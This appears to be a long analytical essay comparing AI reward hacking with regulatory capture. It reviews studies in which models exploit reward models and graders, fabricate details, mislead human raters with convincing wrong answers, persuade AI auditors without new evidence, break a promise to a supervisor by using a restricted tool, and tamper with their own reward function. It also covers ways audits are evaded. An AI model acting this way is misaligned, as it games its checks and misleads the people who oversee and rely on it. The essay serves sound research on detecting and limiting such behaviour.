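Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the biologist George Price developed for natural selection. If s measures how much of a trait a response has, and ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one, the average level of the trait changes by

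ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait gain probability. Suppose half of a policy's responses are flattering. If one update multiplies the probability of each flattering response by 1.1 and of every other response by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and the flattering share rises from 50% to 55%. If flattery keeps the same relative advantage, it reaches 88% after ten updates. The equation also describes the companies with lenient auditors, with growth in place of ω. It applies whether a trait spreads because somebody wants it, because it fools the corrector, or because it happens to occur alongside something useful.

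Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from somebody, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the suggestion. The share of suggestions that were right ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. This makes sense for a weak model, because a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess among four options. Even so, training produced a habit that nobody had asked for, although the grading contained no mistakes.

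The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides larger-scale evidence. Borrowing from population genetics, it predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common they were beforehand and how much the reward favoured them, without any assumption about what the model wanted. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains in the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79.

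The same process could explain why Wen and colleagues' raters made more mistakes after RLHF, even if the model had no representation of the rater. Their result is closer to capture than Soubki and colleagues', because misleading a rater directly raises the score.

### Models that side with their grader

Training may nevertheless produce something closer to intent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, so it is a corrector. Reward-seeking is hard to identify because a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

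The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it learned the grader rewards, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader. The researchers put these claims in training documents rather than in the prompt, where the model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

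The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favoured the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little.

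Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it couldn't complete without the tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they stated that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

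*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes how the researchers checked their method. They trained one model to defer to users, one to the grader and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The grader's average influence on that model's coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

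This is much better evidence of purpose than a rise in approval. The late version of o3 acted differently depending on what it believed its corrector wanted, and sometimes gave that as its reason. However, the results come from unreleased versions of one model, and the trend doesn't appear in every evaluation. Obeying a corrector is also different from influencing one. Enron got rid of Bass because it disliked his judgement, whereas the o3 versions gave the grader what they thought it wanted, putting it ahead of users and developers. That isn't an attempt to change the grader, although it harms the principal if the grader is flawed.

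This tendency may come from selection. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind of task gets 10 chances to earn a reward, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward, and doing that, gets 1,000. The habit could therefore become more common than the trick even if it was much rarer at the start. This remains a prediction about training in general, but it fits the trend in the o3 versions. Training has no intentions, but it could produce a model whose behaviour is hard to describe without referring to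 intentions.

### Rules about motives and rules about choice

Whether capture requires intent affects which rules can prevent it. Laws against bribery and obstruction depend on intent, which is hard to prove. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's obstruction conviction over the question of intent. Such laws also don't address capture that occurs when every rating agency is honest, or when a developer drops careful raters because it believes they are careless.

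Rules about who chooses the evaluator, such as random assignment, don't require proof of a motive. They prevent companies from ending up with lenient evaluators, whether by deliberately shopping for them or through a long series of innocent choices. But they can't remove an evaluator's own interests. The patent examiners Tabakovic and Wollmann studied favoured their future employers despite roughly random assignment. These rules also wouldn't stop selection inside training, because a developer that assigned its raters at random would still train its policy towards whatever those raters mistakenly approved.

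## Gaming a fixed evaluator and weakening the evaluator

A policy can exploit its raters' mistakes without changing how well they rate, but it might also make them worse at rating. AI researchers call both "reward hacking", a loose term for scoring well without doing what the developers wanted, but the two need different fixes. If a test leaves something out, the developers can add it, but that won't help much if whoever marks the test has become careless.

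One way to tell gaming from weakening is to have the evaluator judge an old case again. If it is as accurate as before, the party it evaluates has only gamed it, but if it is less accurate, something has weakened it. Enron weakened its auditor, Andersen, by having Carl Bass taken off Enron work, because Andersen would then have judged even an old Enron deal without him. A company that switches to a more lenient auditor changes neither auditor.

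### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists developed the theory of how employees game performance measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary.

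The paper proves that the critics can be right. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how careful he is. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, however small, only hours spent on speed earn him extra money, so he spends every hour on speed. The homeowner should therefore offer no bonus if a careless job is worthless to them.

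This result is extreme because speed and care compete for the same hours. With some other tasks, doing one makes the other easier. If teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them to think, a bonus for reading scores gives teachers a reason to do more of both. Where tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker incentives, or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

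They say little about employees who tamper with the measure, but one of their examples is a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. This goes further than neglecting curiosity, because it weakened the test itself. The same pupils would now get higher marks on it without knowing any more.

### A distortion index for AI systems

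*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI. In its model, an answer has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the policy divides a fixed amount of effort among all of them. The policy behaves as if a share λ of its motivation came from the score and the rest from what the principal wants.

For each quality, let w be its value to the principal and r the reward the evaluation gives for it. The distortion index D compares the policy's actual motivation with the ideal:

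D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers the quality, and D = 1 − λ if it doesn't.

Suppose an assistant summarises research, and the principal cares equally about readability and accuracy, so w is 1 for both. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so extra effort helps less and less. The effort budget is 10 and λ is one half. The policy divides its effort in proportion to the square of D. An ideal policy would spend five units on each quality, for a total value of 4.47.

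| What the score rewards | D, readability | D, accuracy | Effort on each | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability only, r = 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 9 and 1 | 4.00 |
| Readability only, r = 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 and 2 | 4.24 |
| Readability only, r = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.6 and 2.4 | 4.30 |
| Both qualities, r = 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 |

Whenever the score leaves out accuracy, accuracy gets less than its five units. Wang and Huang prove that this holds generally in their model. If the evaluation omits at least one quality and the score has some influence on the policy, the policy never devotes more than the ideal effort to the omitted qualities, and devotes strictly less if every quality gets some effort. The principal always ends up worse off than with an ideal policy. The proof is sound, and the result doesn't depend on any particular training method.

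The paper's rule for reading the index is less reliable. It states that a covered quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. But in the third row, readability has an index of 0.9 and gets 7.6 units instead of 5, because accuracy's index is even lower. The index is therefore useful for comparing qualities, as in the paper's account of sycophancy, where raters reward pleasing the user too much relative to accuracy. It can't predict which of several unmeasured qualities will suffer most relative to its value, since they all have the same index.

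The model also assumes that the policy's aims, apart from the score, are exactly right. If the score rewarded nothing, D would be 0.5 for both qualities and the policy would divide its effort perfectly. This corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, which makes sense for a builder who is already willing to follow instructions. But training is a large part of how a policy comes to pursue accuracy. So the proposition describes how an incomplete score distorts a policy whose aims are otherwise right, which no developer can assume.

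### Can one score control many qualities?

Wang and Huang reject the objection that a single reward model could judge the whole answer at once. They argue that a single score lets the policy optimize in only one direction and leaves everything else uncontrolled.

Their own model contradicts their claim. In the last row of the table, a single score, the sum of two rewards, produces the ideal division of effort. Moving effort either way would lower the score, so one score controls both qualities. The difficulty is in making the score respond to every quality in the right proportions, not in having only one score.

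A single score makes faults harder to diagnose. If a policy allocates nine units to readability and one to accuracy, it gets the same score as a policy that does the reverse. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't tell which quality was lacking.

The point matters for their other main result, which concerns AI agents that use tools such as web browsers and code editors. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another, because the agent must combine them correctly. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. Developers limited to five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100.

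Given those assumptions, coverage does shrink towards zero. But one check can cover many combinations. If an agent has to repair a website, testing whether the site works will catch site-breaking mistakes from almost any pair of tools, though it will miss mistakes that leave the site working but insecure. The paper responds with the argument about single scores, which fails. It also claims that distortion must grow as coverage falls, citing its first proposition, but that proposition compares the policy only with the ideal, not across different levels of coverage.

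### When confusing the evaluator pays

Wang and Huang call gaming a fixed evaluator the "Goodhart regime". In their "Campbell regime", the policy spends some of its effort on making its output harder to assess. They conjecture that a policy will start doing this once its capability, meaning its budget of effort, passes some threshold, and that just above this threshold a more capable policy may be worse for the principal. They say they haven't proved either claim.

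An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that quality and score both equal the square root of effort, and that a policy can divert four units of effort to making its work confusing, which adds 0.5 to its score. With a budget of 10, honest work scores 3.16 and confusing work scores 2.95. With a budget of 100, honest work scores 10 and confusing work scores 10.30, because the last four units of honest effort add only about 0.20. The policy switches to confusing work at a budget of about 18. True quality then drops from 4.25 to 3.75 and doesn't recover until the budget reaches about 22.

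However, the direction of this result depends on how much of the budget it takes to confuse the evaluator. Suppose it takes 40% of the budget instead of four units, perhaps because the evaluator uses AI tools that improve along with the policy. Confusing the evaluator is then worthwhile only when the budget is below about 5, and a more capable policy would stop doing it. Wang and Huang assume that as the policy becomes more capable, evaluation never improves and the gain from manipulation grows. Both assumptions are plausible if the evaluator's abilities stay fixed, but neither is obvious if the evaluator has access to similar AI.

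Their Campbell regime also doesn't quite fit the phrase "degrading the evaluator". An evaluator who struggles with a confusing answer may still judge a clear one just as well as before, so the old case would show no change. Producing hard-to-check output is an advanced form of gaming, and the best-known experiment on human raters examined this form.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters made more mistakes after RLHF. The clearest measure is how often they approved a wrong answer. The researchers calculated this only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates covered the same questions.

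| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For the questions about passages, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. For the programs, raters could write and run their own tests. Before RLHF, a faulty program typically failed the first of these tests. After RLHF, faulty programs could pass all the raters' tests and were also harder to read.

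Training moved the answers toward weaknesses the raters already had. The raters themselves hadn't got worse. They didn't know which version had produced an answer, and they never saw the same question twice. They used the full three minutes on passages for both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds against 540). Most raters made more errors on the trained version's output, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

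Later work has cast doubt on how ordinary the training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the passage task. The policy received only about the first tenth of a typical passage, and for 86–88% of questions that part didn't contain enough information to answer, so the policy had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. In their reruns, the trained models each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

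Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage and used a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they reintroduced the problems with missing text but kept the newer policy, accuracy was barely better than guessing, although the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

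*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that common training software often cuts long inputs short, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long text. The first point explains how the problem arose, but a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid it. The second is somewhat persuasive, although the study's raters did have the passage.

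The critique also has gaps, since it retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. The damage was probably smaller on the programming task, where roughly a third of the prompts were cut short. The experiment still shows that people approve many more wrong answers when training has optimized those answers to look right. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF produces such answers when the policy has the information it needs to be correct, so it is also weaker evidence against the optimistic view that correctors will notice drift.

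### An auditor that hears a reply

The evaluator can also be an AI model that listens to the party it is checking. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a test that the blog's writer, Rohit Krishnan, ran in 2026 with 150 borderline cases. They concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosures that accompany a new AI model. Each case went as follows:

1. One model, the actor, made a decision and presented evidence that supported it but fell short of what the policy required.
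2. Another model, the auditor, gave a private verdict.
3. In most versions of the test, the actor then replied.
4. The auditor gave its final verdict.

Krishnan counted a case as a failure when the auditor first objected, the actor supplied no new admissible evidence, and the auditor still approved the decision, with or without caveats. When the actor did not reply to the auditor, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the actor did reply, the failure rate was 12%. When the auditor also received a reminder to stay independent and not to accept a confident tone or a polished explanation as evidence, the rate fell to 4%.

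These numbers are small. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, a run of 25 cases would contain no failures about 4% of the time. Finding none in 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%. So the test gives some reason to think replies matter, but it can't show how much.

Some of the failures may also have been reasonable decisions. In Krishnan's main example, a model met the overall standard for release but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The policy allowed such weaknesses if the developer disclosed them. The actor admitted the gap and proposed releasing the model with a disclosure, and in one case in eight the auditor agreed. The actor's reply contained no new evidence, but it addressed the disclosure rule. All the failures that remained after the reminder came from this type of case. Krishnan considers requiring auditors to maintain an objection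 until they receive new evidence or explicitly withdraw it, but points out that a good argument about the same facts can justify changing one's mind.

The auditor may also have needed little persuading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which AI judges gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence. In most of them, the judge had just listed the evidence against its verdict, and no interested party had responded to that evidence. A better test of persuasion would present the same argument in different ways. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) does this by comparing a model that receives an objection in conversation with one that sees both answers side by side and picks the better one.

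In Krishnan's test, the reply changed the auditor's verdict but not its parameters, the numbers set by training, and the auditor would have started the next case with no memory of the conversation. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found similar evidence that pressure can change a model's answer without removing its ability. The model Llama 3.3 70B answered 96.2% of 500 maths problems correctly, but only 90.2% when given a confident but wrong hint. After an auditing model that didn't know the answers commented on whether the reasoning supported the conclusion, accuracy rose to 96.6%. An Andersen partner who approved a deal after hearing Enron's explanation would remember it at the next audit, whereas a developer can restart an AI auditor without any memory of the last one.

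### Correctors that do change

Human overseers can't be restarted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. They also get less practice at the work, so they lose the skills to notice a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 for automated systems in general. An overseer in this state would do worse on an old case than before, so the overseer has actually weakened.

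Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports. But if the paper is right, the overseer weakens without any manipulation. An agent that is nearly always correct could make its overseer inattentive as effectively as a deceptive one, perhaps more so.

An AI system can also attack a corrector directly. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes a test model that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable flaws. The model later tampered with its own reward function in simulations, which Anthropic's publicly available models did not do to the same degree.

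Ordinary RLHF does little to train a policy to weaken its raters permanently, because it rewards each response separately. Suppose a flattering response earns one extra point and also makes the rater give every later response an extra point. Training will favour flattery because of the first point but not because of the later ones, since later responses receive them whether or not they flatter. The rater may still become more lenient, but only as a side effect.

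This protection disappears when one reward covers a long series of actions. An agent that alters its grader early in a task benefits at the end of the same task, so training can reinforce the alteration. The same would be true of Krishnan's actor if a developer trained it on the auditor's final verdicts. Every reply that turned an objection into an approval would earn a reward, even if it contained no evidence.

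## An experiment that treats reward models as regulators

AI researchers can train the same policy against several reward models and compare the results, whereas economists can't rerun an industry's history with a different regulator. Wang and colleagues did this in October 2026 to test predictions from the economics of regulation. They treat the policy as a firm, the reward model as its regulator, and a gold reward as the measure of social welfare. A reward model built on the same base model as the policy represents a regulator recruited from the industry, and occasional checks against the gold reward represent audits.

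### Rent and the capture index

Reward models use different scales, so the researchers expressed every score in standard deviations, based on responses that the models wrote before reinforcement learning. The rent of a response is the part of its score that the gold reward doesn't back:

rent = reward model's score − gold reward.

If a response scores 1.5 with the reward model and 0.9 on the gold reward, its rent is 0.6. The capture index applies the same idea to a whole training run:

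capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in the reward model's score).

Suppose training raises a policy's average score from 0.5 to 2.5 and its gold reward from 0.5 to 1.7. The index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4, so 40% of the gain in score is rent. An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, and an index above 1 means quality fell.

The name is misleading because each reward model stayed fixed during training, so the policy did not weaken it. The index measures how much the policy exploited the reward model.

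Some rent would also appear without any gaming. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain why in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an earlier experiment with a gold reward. If a reward model's score is the gold reward plus random noise, then picking high-scoring responses partly means picking those whose noise happened to raise their scores. The reward models that Wang and colleagues used in training had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, so on this simple account, noise alone would leave about 29% of any gain unbacked. This benchmark is rough, since training does more than pick among existing responses, but it makes an index of 0.4 less alarming.

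### Models and method

The researchers used small open models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each family supplied a policy and the base for several reward models. The researchers first trained each policy to imitate ordinary conversations.

The three starting policies generated about 111,500 pairs of responses, with equal shares from each family, and the label for the better response in each pair was based on the gold reward. Every reward model trained on these same pairs, so none could favour its own family just because its training data contained more of that family's responses. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters.

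Trained on 20,000 pairs each, the Qwen reward models agreed with the gold reward on 87% of new pairs, compared with 80% for Llama and 79% for OLMo. Comparing these models directly would have mixed the effect of model family with the effect of accuracy. The researchers therefore trained other Qwen reward models on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered their accuracy to about 80%.

They then applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a policy writes up to 256 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The policy never changes, so this reveals biases the reward model already has. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes over 600 updates and can learn to exploit those biases. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama reward models, with three runs for each of the four pairings. They fixed their hypotheses and measures before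 each experiment and logged later changes.

### Reward kept rising after quality stopped

At the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was rent. The table also shows how the policies behaved in two separate tests, one on things that don't exist and one on ordinary factual questions.

| | Capture index | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to factual questions | Answered factual questions correctly |
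|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy before training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama policy before training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

In the first run that paired Qwen with Qwen, the gold reward peaked at update 370 and then stayed flat, while the reward model's score kept rising. The capture index rose from 0.07 at update 50 to 0.39 at update 600. Noise alone can't explain this plateau, because in Gao and colleagues' simple model the gold reward keeps rising whenever the score does.

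The gold reward never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on drifting from the starting model, and conclude that rent-seeking was "mostly a transfer", meaning that the policy gained without much loss of welfare. This is fair for ordinary prompts. On 67% of them, AI judges from a different model family preferred the trained Qwen policy's responses to its earlier ones.

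But those prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions. The Llama policy trained against the Llama reward model fell from 35% correct answers to 2%, and the damage didn't appear in an average over ordinary prompts. A flat gold reward therefore doesn't show that rent-seeking was harmless.

### What the reward models paid for

Wang and colleagues call the extra score for a feature its price, which they measured by deleting only that feature from a response and scoring the response again. When a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen reward model, formatting such as headings and lists accounted for 35% of the rent. Against the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of external resources accounted for about 5%. Longer responses were associated with 14–30% of the rent, depending on the pairing, though this overlaps with formatting. Features like these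 explained at most half of the rent. The researchers also looked for text addressed to the grader and found none.

To look for less visible strategies, the researchers asked the policies about 300 invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest response would be to say that the policy can't verify that the item exists. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored responses with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than responses that honestly expressed uncertainty. Policies trained against it invented details almost every time. Policies trained against the Llama reward model mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead.

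The researchers' description of the first result as learning to fabricate is a little strong, because the policies already fabricated 83% and 95% of the time. The Llama reward model caused the larger change.

Reward model scores also predict behaviour less reliably than the researchers suggest. On the Llama policy's early responses, the Llama reward model also scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. Yet training against it cut that policy's fabrication from 95% to 30%, presumably because deflecting the question scored even higher. A developer who compared only the scores for fabrication and honest uncertainty would have expected fabrication to increase.

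Sycophancy, here meaning adopting a user's wrong suggestion, followed a different pattern. The reward models scored sycophantic responses about the same as other responses, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Sycophancy was therefore over-rewarded, but a policy gained no reward by becoming more sycophantic. Among responses that committed to an answer, the effect of a wrong suggestion stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies increase the behaviors a reward model rewards, while faults that it only fails to penalize persist without growing.

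*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier work in which some kinds of sycophancy did grow after RLHF, perhaps because the preference data favoured agreement. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because the preferences in their experiment came from gold reward models that penalised sycophancy, not from people who may enjoy being agreed with. Their result therefore gives no reassurance about reward models trained on such people's choices.

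There is some evidence that larger models respond to similar incentives. In three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat in a final stage that used no reward model.

### Reward models from the policy's own family

If captured regulators tend to come from the industry they regulate, a reward model from the same model family as the policy might be easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues call this the revolving-door effect. The label fits loosely, since the patent examiners who favoured future employers could gain jobs by doing so, which a reward model can't. The Lake Charles inspectors are a closer parallel because they shared a background with the people they inspected.

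Reward models favoured their own family. In best-of-n selection, they gave its responses about 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more rent than reward models from other families did. *RewardBench 2* (2025) independently found a similar slight preference, which remained after separating reward models by their training data.

But this premium didn't grow under pressure. The table shows the capture index after reinforcement learning moved each policy the same distance from its starting point.

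| | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Llama policy | 0.45 | 0.17 |

A negative index means that the gold reward rose more than the score. The Qwen reward model's index is 0.28 higher than the Llama reward model's, whether the policy is Qwen or Llama. The average index is 0.155 for both same-family and mixed pairings. So the index depended on the reward model and on the policy, but not on whether the two came from the same family.

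With only three runs per pairing, the 95% interval for the family effect is −0.10 to +0.10, so a modest effect is still possible. The experiment also removed one likely source of favouritism by giving every reward model the same training data. A company that trains its reward model mostly on its own policy's responses might get a different result.

The amount of training data mattered more. When reward models picked the best of 64 responses, the average capture index was 0.42 for those trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Gao and colleagues had also found that more data reduced exploitation. In their experiment, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters showed nearly the same gap between reward and gold reward, but two sizes of an old model are too few to show that capability makes no difference.

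### Audits and fines

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled crime as a choice in which offenders weigh the gain against the expected punishment. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a 2% chance of a $50 fine deters as much as a 20% chance of a $5 fine. Wang and colleagues tested whether the same holds for the Qwen policy, using the Qwen reward model.

Each response had a fixed chance of being audited. Unaudited responses received the reward model's score, while audited ones received their gold reward minus a fine of F for each unit of rent above a tolerance. If a response's rent exceeds the tolerance by 0.3, the fine is 1.5 when F = 5 and 15 when F = 50. With audit chances of 20% and 2% respectively, the expected fine is 0.3 in both cases.

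| Audit rule | Share of responses audited | F | Judges preferred trained policy to starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Gold reward but no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |

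The judges' preferences are a better measure than the capture index, because audits feed the gold reward into training and so partly train the policy on that index. At the same expected fine, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Auditing ten times as often raised the judges' preference for the trained policy by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5).

People may respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty, but a policy can produce this result without weighing risks. The researchers partly attribute it to noise. When audits were rare and severe, a few heavily fined responses dominated the updates in which they appeared, and the most extreme adjustment was almost four times as large as under frequent mild audits.

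Frequent audits also bring more of the gold reward into training. The researchers think this matters less than the fines, because replacing 5% of scores without a fine added only 1.4 points. I find this unconvincing for the comparison between rare and frequent audits. If the benefit grew in proportion to frequency, it would be 0.6 points at 2% and 5.6 points at 20%, a difference of 5 points, which is more than the 4.2 observed. The benefit probably grows more slowly, since replacing every score added only 9.1 points. Only a run that replaced 20% of scores without a fine could separate the effect of the fines from that of the extra gold reward, and the study didn't include one.

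Targeted audits checked a response when the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama reward model did. Per thousand audits, they raised the judges' preference by 0.26 points, compared with 0.28 for random audits at 5%. The researchers base their claim that random audits are as efficient on this comparison. However, each extra audit helps less than the one before. Random audits at 20% used 2.4 times as many checks as targeted ones but raised the judges' preference less, so targeting looks better for a developer who can run more audits than the smallest budget allows.

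A policy can learn to stay just below a fixed audit threshold, much as taxpayers often report incomes just below a threshold at which tax rises. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more responses than expected just below their audit threshold, and almost no excess under random audits. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. The rule also led to more audits than planned, because the policy's drift raised the share of audited responses from 5% to 8.2%.

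*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for targeted audits. The study trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test. At the start, the model cheated on about a quarter of its answers. Late in training, the cheating rate was 53% without audits and 36–52% with random audits of a third of the passing answers. Targeted audits with the same penalty reduced the rate almost to zero with about half as many checks.

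Li and colleagues' training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem, so it reinforces a cheating answer most when few of the others pass. They therefore audited the problems with the fewest passing answers first. Targeting may have helped more in their experiment because it picked the answers that training would otherwise have reinforced most, whereas disagreement between two reward models is a less direct guide to which answers those are.

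They also tried a much heavier penalty with audits of only 10% of passing answers. Cheating fell to 2%, then rose to 10%, and reached 45% when training continued. This was a single run, but its result fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that heavier penalties are a poor substitute for checking.

### How far the results reach

All these figures come from small models and English prompts, and no person rated the responses. The gold reward is a pair of models from one developer, which also labelled the reward models' training data. The two models agreed with each other on 91% of test pairs, while the outside AI judges agreed with their average on 85–86%. Any mistake the two gold models share counts as quality in this experiment.

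The larger gap is that the experiment doesn't test influence. No policy changed a reward model, and no policy could change the gold reward used for auditing. The experiment therefore tests how a firm exploits a regulator with fixed weaknesses. It can't show whether a policy makes its corrector worse, an effect that would undermine the argument from continual correction.

### When developers edit the reward model

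Developers often revise reward models, and how a policy reacts to a revision is a separate question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, published in November. They took six policies trained in the same set-up and continued training each one with nine different reward models, making 54 runs of 200 updates each. Eight of the reward models had been altered to give more or less reward for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and resource lists. The ninth, a placebo, was retrained without any such change.

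They predicted each policy's reaction beforehand with a version of George Price's equation:

change in a feature ∝ Cov(feature, change in score).

Suppose a policy writes two 200-word responses without headings and two 400-word responses with them, and a new reward model adds one point for headings. The covariance between length and the change in score is positive (50), so the forecast is that responses will get longer. The reward for length itself has not changed, but the longer responses are the ones with headings.

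This method predicted the direction of all 20 changes where its forecast was the same for every starting policy. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length, compared with 50% for adding up the reward values of individual features. These figures exclude two alterations under which responses grew until many hit the length limit.

Rent was harder to predict. The forecast ranked the alterations almost perfectly over the first 30 updates, but by the end of training the ranking had reversed. One alteration, which made headings less valuable and list markers more valuable, had the lowest rent early on, at 0.03 standard deviations below the placebo. By the end it had the highest, at 0.23 above, so a developer who relied on a short trial would have chosen the wrong alteration.

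Part of the trouble may be that not all formatting is rent. When the researchers deleted only headings and bold text, the gold reward fell by more than the reward model's score did, so penalising those features would discourage useful formatting.

Other experiments found that correcting one fault can move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised long responses during training. The responses became shorter, but they expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, a length penalty reduced the judges' preference for the trained policy to 60%, below the level without correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. To tell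 the two apart, the developer has to train a policy against the edited reward model and examine the policy's behaviour.

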